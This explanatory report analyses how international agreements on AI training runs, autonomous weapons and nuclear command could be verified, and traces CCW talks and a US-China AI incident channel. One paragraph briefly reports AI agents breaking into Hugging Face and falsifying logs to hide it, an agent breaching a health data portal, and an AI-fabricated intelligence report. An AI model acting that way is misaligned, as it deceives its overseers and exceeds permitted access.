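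Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel would fail if a short secret lead gave one state a large advantage, or if the rules exposed valuable company secrets. They assume that the leading countries will reach AGI at about the same time, and that being first won't let a state eliminate its rivals. The cartel therefore suits targeting software and drones better than a race to superintelligence. Even for those weapons, marking would only make it easier to negotiate limits later.

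### Checking large training runs

Rules on training the largest models have the best prospects. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain number of operations before it started, and let the other monitor it. The agreement would give each side warning without requiring either to stop. Both might want this if they thought a surprise would harm them more than secrecy could help them, but a state that expected a small lead to become decisive would refuse.

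An example shows how much computing is involved. A company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose the company uses 40 percent of that capacity. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the chips perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

A state that hid 1,000 such chips would need 900 days to do the same work. By then, the model would probably be far behind its competitors. A state with 100 hidden chips would need nearly 25 years.

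Inspectors would therefore have to track chips, starting at the few factories that make them. Each chip would have a serial number, and its owner would have to report its location and account for it if it broke. The count would have to be very accurate. If a country owned a million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 99 percent of them, the missing 10,000 would be enough for the whole 90-day run.

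A lower threshold requires an even more accurate count of chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that a state with 1,000 hidden chips could break in 29 days. With 16 chips it would take about five years, which helps explain why the draft requires owners to put any cluster of more than 16 chips in a monitored building.

Satellites can find big data centres and the power lines that feed them without anyone's permission. But they can't show what the computers are doing, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of the subject cited here. To find that out, inspectors would need to go inside, count the chips, look at how cables connect them, and compare records of chip use with the electricity the building consumed.

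Hardware could do some of this verification without showing inspectors the model. A chip, or a sealed device attached to its network cable, would compute a short code from the data passing through it. The code would change if anyone altered the data, but it wouldn't reveal the data. Inspectors could later choose random parts of the computation, have a trusted computer repeat them, and check that the codes matched.

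Inspectors would have to repeat only a small share of a company's computing work to check its records. Suppose a company divides its work into 10,000 segments and falsifies the records of 100 to hide part of a banned run. Repeating 300 segments chosen at random, or 3 percent, would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

Harack and colleagues propose a version that combines special-purpose monitoring devices in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have examined and trust to run the checks privately. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that armed forces will use the computers for secret work. The estimate is still a forecast about equipment that companies would have to build and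 install on a huge scale. Because undeclared chips send no records to anyone, the devices can only supplement the search for hidden chips.

### Getting under the threshold

Better algorithms would help a cheating state most. Scher and colleagues estimate that they cut the computing needed by two-thirds a year. At that rate, the state with 1,000 hidden chips would finish sooner if it waited a year before starting. The equivalent run would then take 300 days instead of 900, for a total of 665 days including the wait. After four years of such progress, the run would take 11 days.

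If governments lowered the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep up, they would soon be regulating universities and small companies, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips. The draft treaty instead forbids research into better methods, but that ban is even harder to verify because a researcher may need only a few chips or a notebook.

A state could also spread a training run over several sites. Ten hidden sites with 1,000 chips each could complete the original run in 90 days if the links between them were perfect. If slow links wasted a fifth of the chips' capacity, it would take about 113 days. Harack and colleagues assume that such training will work with little loss, so they would apply the rules to small data centres as well as large ones. Splitting the run across several companies or countries would make it even harder to notice that the parts were connected.

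Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run by spending more time reasoning. A treaty that counted only training operations would miss these gains. He still thinks large training runs are worth monitoring for now, because they need so many chips and so much power and give some warning before the model is ready. But he considers the operation count a temporary measure that governments would have to replace.

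### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley's main argument is that solving one verification problem can worsen another. AI tools that extract more information from each data-centre report would help analysts catch more cheating, but would also reveal more that the analysts have no right to know. A series of harmless-looking usage records might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of breakdowns might show how quickly a country could mobilise its computers in a war. The inspected state also has to worry about what its rival could learn from today's records with future tools.

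In the earlier example, the states could agree when each ten percentage points of detection exposed secrets worth 1. If better analysis raised that figure to 1.5, the inspected state would accept no more than a 33 percent chance of detection. Its rival would still need 40 percent, so better monitoring would prevent an agreement. Agreement would become easier if the tools improved detection faster than they exposed secrets.

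Domestic politics can then make the dispute worse. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increases the fear of spying. Some of their objections will be sound, but others will be attempts to defeat the treaty by asking for certainty that no inspection can provide.

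Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing checks to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and letting the inspected state see exactly what information leaves the site. An article in Lawfare describes an early demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The organisations inspected the same code, then ran it on private data without revealing the data to each other. This was a small, friendly test, and nobody has shown that such methods would hold up against a hostile state's intelligence service. The methods also can't stop that service from combining the results with satellite photographs, job advertisements and spies' reports.

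The circle Daley describes is plausible but not inevitable. The United States and the Soviet Union decided that a treaty was worth the exposure when they let inspectors stand at each other's factory gates. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's latest book argues that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can open the way to arms control. The missile treaty of 1987 fits that pattern, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power only two years earlier.

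### Weapons that a software update can change

Limits on autonomous weapons may be harder to verify than limits on large training runs, which take months and a great deal of electricity. An autonomous drone may differ from a supervised one by a few lines of code. Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every attack. One version of the software shows the operator a target and waits for approval, while another waits two seconds and then attacks if nobody has objected. A technician could switch a whole fleet from the first version to the second in an afternoon.

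More thorough inspections would run into Coe and Vaynman's problem, because an enemy who saw the code a drone uses to recognise tanks would also learn how to disguise them. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and think they would still be limited after five years of work. They blame politics as much as technology, since armed forces don't want rivals to examine weapons that may soon have to be used against those rivals.

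Evidence may be easier to find after an attack. Specialists learned a lot from the wreckage of the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, including which computer chose the target. The group's radio silence was another clue, though not a conclusive one, because operators steer some drones through a long fibre-optic cable. A treaty could require armies to keep sealed records of who approved each attack and to open them when another state made a complaint. But a country at war would be unlikely to hand over its records, and a record of approval doesn't prove that a person considered the attack. An operator who approved 200 attacks in an hour would have had 18 seconds for each. Inspectors could count drones instead, but that would work only under a ban on all small armed drones, which few armies at war would accept.

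A rule that people must make nuclear launch decisions is even harder to verify. To show a rival that no machine could order a launch, a state would have to let the rival inspect its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and that would show the rival how to disable them. States also disagree about what they would be checking. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds no shared definition of "human control", or even of having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". "In the loop" usually means that a person must approve an action, and "on the loop" means that a person can stop it.

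It is also hard in practice to decide which uses of AI a limit should cover. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon's work on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) includes using it to protect NC3 from cyberattack. A rule against any AI in NC3 would forbid that, while under a rule that covered only launch decisions, outsiders would have to guess which programs influenced those decisions.

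This uncertainty matters most when a state fears losing its leaders in a first strike. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials discuss why Russia, unlike the United States, needs an automated chain of command.

### What can be prepared now

Governments could start work on verification before they want a treaty, as Panda (2026) argues in *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter written with James McKeon. Both have worked on nuclear weapons policy, and they think politics has hindered nuclear verification more than technology has. They expect the same with AI, but still recommend doing the technical work now, bringing technical advisers together early, and setting up an exchange between verification experts.

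They also warn against confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while arms-control inspections let rivals check whether they are each keeping to limits on their weapons. People who use nuclear verification as a model for AI often switch between the two. The difference matters because an American regulator might convince Congress that a company had followed the rules without convincing Beijing.

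Nuclear arms control offers two models for early work on verification. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the comprehensive test ban of 1996. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping later agreements. In 1974, the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but they didn't bring it into force until 1990, after the experiment had helped them agree on how to measure the explosions.

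AI needs a much faster version of this. Daley suggests that laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and security agencies begin with short exercises, run separately in each country or unofficially between them. The exercises would test how much cheating a proposed check detects and how much other information it reveals. A panel trusted by both sides could publish the conclusions while keeping the methods of evasion secret.

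*The Scramble*, an online essay, estimates that fewer than 100 people work full time on monitoring and verifying the most advanced AI. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, warns that skilled negotiators may also become scarce because nuclear talks have stalled for so long.

The exercises would also have to measure how quickly inspectors work, which mattered less for missiles that stayed in their silos for decades. If inspectors took four months to investigate a suspicious 90-day training run, the company would have finished training the model, and could have copied it, before the inspection ended.

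## What the military powers have accepted so far

No treaty applies such checks to military AI, because none of the leading military powers has accepted a binding limit on it. They have agreed to keep working on a text about autonomous weapons. The United States and China have also said that humans should control nuclear launch decisions, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

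### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Most of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Members add protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. The latest protocol dates from 2003 and covers explosives left behind after wars (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

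The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal. If each had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text and decided independently, all of them would accept it only about 28 percent of the time. In practice, a proposal's chances depend far more on a few governments with advanced weapons programmes than on how many others support it.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks back to informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that accountability can't pass from people to machines. Since then, most of the changes have been to the group's instructions. In 2021, according to a UN (2022) document, members asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023, according to a UN (2025) document,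 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a binding treaty or voluntary guidelines, so states that wanted either could accept the word.

Support for going further grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But the CCW itself was barely functioning. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the members' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, during which they adopted a report and set the next year's dates.

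The experts finally agreed on their elements on 4 September 2026. The fullest account is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from a Japanese news site. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and when to strike. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia would probably count, since its operators chose an area and its software selected the propane tanks. A strike would fall outside the definition if an officer picked the target from Maven's list and ordered the attack.

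States would keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command. They would also limit the types of target, the area and the length of an operation, and make sure, where feasible, that someone could switch the weapon off. Other measures address biased data and people's tendency to trust machines too readily. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out that the experts had agreed on no specific prohibitions and had mostly restated general principles of the laws of war. It wanted two bans, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second ban had wide support but was left out of the final text.

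### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and supporters of a treaty hoped the 2026 conference would start formal negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed drafting a binding protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested taking two years.

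In a paper dated 4 November, the United States argued for voluntary guidance because states could apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. It added that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

| Proposal or decision | What it would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
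| United States | Voluntary text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Text of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The protocol on blinding lasers entered into force a little under three years after its adoption in October 1995. If states finished a protocol on autonomous weapons in late 2027 and it took as long, it would bind its first members in 2030, only months after the voluntary text that Washington had in mind. This weakens the American argument about speed. The American argument about revision is stronger, since changing a protocol would again need everyone's agreement.

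On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The ICRC later cited the vote as a call by 163 states to negotiate, but not all of them were asking for a treaty, because the resolution doesn't specify a binding instrument. Anews reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that backed a treaty at the conference itself. The support isn't new, as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records a vote of 164 to 6 in the full assembly a year earlier.

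The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over procedure. Diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but they reached a decision early on Saturday, 21 November, after all-night talks.

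Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". He blames both Russia and the United States for the result; his employer, Lex International, supports a treaty. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report that draws on the Guardian, cites diplomats who thought Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while the American delegates looked for a compromise. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel among the arms producers that weakened the agreement. The final document doesn't record who objected to what.

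China's position was less clear. Antena 3 lists China and Iran among the countries that were open to a new protocol. The same article also lists European and NATO members, but it reports that Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement, so it leaves unclear what the larger European powers would sign.

Under the decision, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, without prejudging the instrument's nature. They must also consider whether the law needs further development. Their first session starts on 1 March 2027, and their report in 2028 must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

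Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The experts must now write the text itself, whereas the 2023 instructions required only a list of elements. But the United States and Russia gave up very little, because the experts must also agree on the text's legal form by consensus, so any one government can keep it voluntary.

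### A treaty without the military powers

States that want a binding treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did for cluster munitions. These weapons scatter many small bomblets, and the ones that don't explode on impact can kill civilians later. After CCW members failed to agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban, Norway invited willing governments to separate talks. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin. More than 110 have since joined it, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

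The ban has still had some effect. Its members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, and the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016. But Russia and Ukraine have both fired them in their war since 2022, and the United States began supplying its own to Ukraine in 2023.

When war looks near, states also find it hard to keep a ban that their likely enemy has not joined. Lithuania left the cluster-munitions treaty in March 2025. It and four other countries that border Russia then left the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which Russia had never joined. 日本時事新聞 raises the same worry about autonomous weapons, because a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan but not the neighbours it fears.

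The UN General Assembly is another possible forum, because a majority there can act over objections. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China joined in 2020. The United States signed but later announced that it wouldn't ratify. The treaty mostly requires governments to assess their arms exports, which is much easier for an army to accept than giving up a weapon.

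A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore define what counts as unacceptable and put pressure on companies, perhaps including some in countries that didn't join. It would do little to protect a state from a rival that hadn't signed. The stigma against cluster munitions was also effective partly because an unexploded bomblet shows what kind of weapon someone used, whereas a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person chose the target.

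An agreement on autonomous weapons could still be early if it covered only some of them. Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch (2026) and Stop Killer Robots urged states to act while these weapons were not yet entrenched in military practice. Many armed forces have yet to build their tactics around them, and the blinding-laser ban succeeded even though one such laser was already on sale. But a ban on the whole class would be late, since Russia and Ukraine already use autonomous drones in a war that each thinks it must not lose.

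The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would require militaries to give up little of value, since commanders have little use for a weapon if they can't tell what it will do. Earlier bans held partly for the same reason. It's discouraging that the experts' text no longer includes even this ban. Some governments may have worried about disputes over what counts as unpredictable, but the American paper and Russia's refusal to "negotiate" suggest that both countries object to new binding rules as such.

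### Human control of nuclear launches

The nuclear powers have found it easier to agree on keeping humans in control of launch decisions. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks). The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia has not joined either statement.

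The 2024 wording is narrower than the 2023 American declaration because it leaves out actions that inform a decision to launch. The two governments didn't define human control or offer each other any way to check compliance.

They agreed on this while nuclear arms control in general was failing. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, so no treaty now limits the American and Russian strategic arsenals. The treaty had also given each side up to 18 inspections a year and regular information about the other's missiles. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to War on the Rocks, the great powers have little interest in new treaties now that China is a third major nuclear power whose arsenal the other two must take into account.

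That makes a formal treaty on AI in nuclear command unlikely soon, but a promise that requires governments to give up almost nothing can survive a bad political climate. It may still be early enough for such promises to matter, because no government is known to let AI order a launch. The main evidence against this is Perimeter, the Soviet system for passing on a launch order if the leadership was dead, which predates modern AI by decades. The leading powers are also adding AI to the warning and communication systems that support launch decisions.

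Russia could join the 2024 statement simply by signing it if it believes it needs no automatic launch, but its fear of losing its leaders may make it reluctant. Extending the statement to the AI systems that supply information to leaders would be harder, because armed forces are already paying for those systems and will come to depend on them.

### A channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, before Xi's visit to the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed that the United States and China notify each other of national-security incidents involving AI. Bessent said that "moving from opaque to more transparency" was important for the two leading AI powers.

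The governments published different accounts of what Trump and Xi then agreed. The American account announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, whose next exchange "will occur" by November 2026, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese account says the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", discuss its possible benefits and harms, and work together against its misuse. It also says that "AI must be kept under human control". The American "will occur" is a firmer commitment than the Chinese "can continue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Berkowitz explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), so the talks aren't limited to systems far beyond human ability.

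Recent accidents had made the risk easier to picture. VOA cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. War on the Rocks describes a more alarming case, in which an intelligence report made up by AI almost led to war between the two countries in the spring, during the campaign against Iran. If that account is accurate, they needed a way to check alarming reports with each other more than a way to report runaway software.

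The channel can't do much until both governments settle some practical matters. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and probably employ technical staff to do it. He thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in either country is a likely trigger for using the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wants any incident that involves nuclear command to reach both leaders quickly. The two governments planned their next round of talks around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November.

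### What hotlines and notifications can do

The dialogue and the channel are only confidence-building measures and do not limit AI. Neither country has to stop, slow or reveal any project, and neither can inspect the other or punish it for staying silent. As War on the Rocks points out, the measures leave the balance of power unchanged, which is probably a large part of why both sides could accept them.

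The Cold War record suggests that hotlines can be worth having. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel said was a mistake. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leaders why, so that they would not think the United States was entering the war.

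A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent for the AI channel. Each country promised to notify the other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. The following year they agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea. In 1987 they set up permanent centres for exchanging notifications, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Obama used this link in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

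A message helps only if the receiver has reason to believe it. Suppose an AI agent cripples a hospital network, and the victim's government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival ordered the attack. The rival then calls to say it was an accident. If an innocent government would make that call 90 percent of the time, and a guilty one would make it 60 percent of the time to escape blame, the chance of guilt falls only to

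(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 22 percent.

If the rival also hands over technical records that a guilty government could fake convincingly only 10 percent of the time, the chance that it is guilty falls to about 3 percent. But those records might reveal how the rival's best systems work, and companies and intelligence agencies would resist handing them over. A call from the rival before the victim has noticed anything would be easier and nearly as convincing, because an attacker would rarely alert its victim.

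Messages can also fail to reach the people who need them. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before the alarm passed. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

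States can easily drop voluntary measures. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. But when it suspended New START that same year, it said it would keep notifying the United States of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. A nuclear power has a strong interest in preventing its test launches from being mistaken for an attack, whatever it thinks of the other side. The AI channel is most likely to last if it covers only incidents that a country would endanger itself by not reporting.

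### How early it is for the most advanced systems

The September agreement could be a first step towards limits on the most advanced general AI systems. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, only a few companies in two countries are near the frontier, and both governments have acknowledged in writing that AI carries risks. If American and Chinese companies had to report serious incidents to their own governments, each government would also learn some of what it needs to know about its industry before it could promise anything about training runs.

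The political signs are less encouraging. In its latest five-year plan, China aims to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and Trump describes AI as a race to win. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, which makes talks on cooperation harder. He told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be near the most the relationship can bear.

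A limit that applied only to AI systems well beyond today's would still come before anyone had them, so neither side would have to give up a product its companies sell or its armed forces use. A cap like the one Scher and colleagues propose would come late, because it would ban training runs that companies already carry out.

The superpowers agreed on their first limits on strategic missiles in 1972, nine years after they set up the hotline in 1963, and the United States put MIRVs into service in the meantime. At the same pace, the first US-Chinese limits on advanced AI would come in 2035, more than seven years after the date by which Miles Brundage expects AI to outperform people at almost all computer work.
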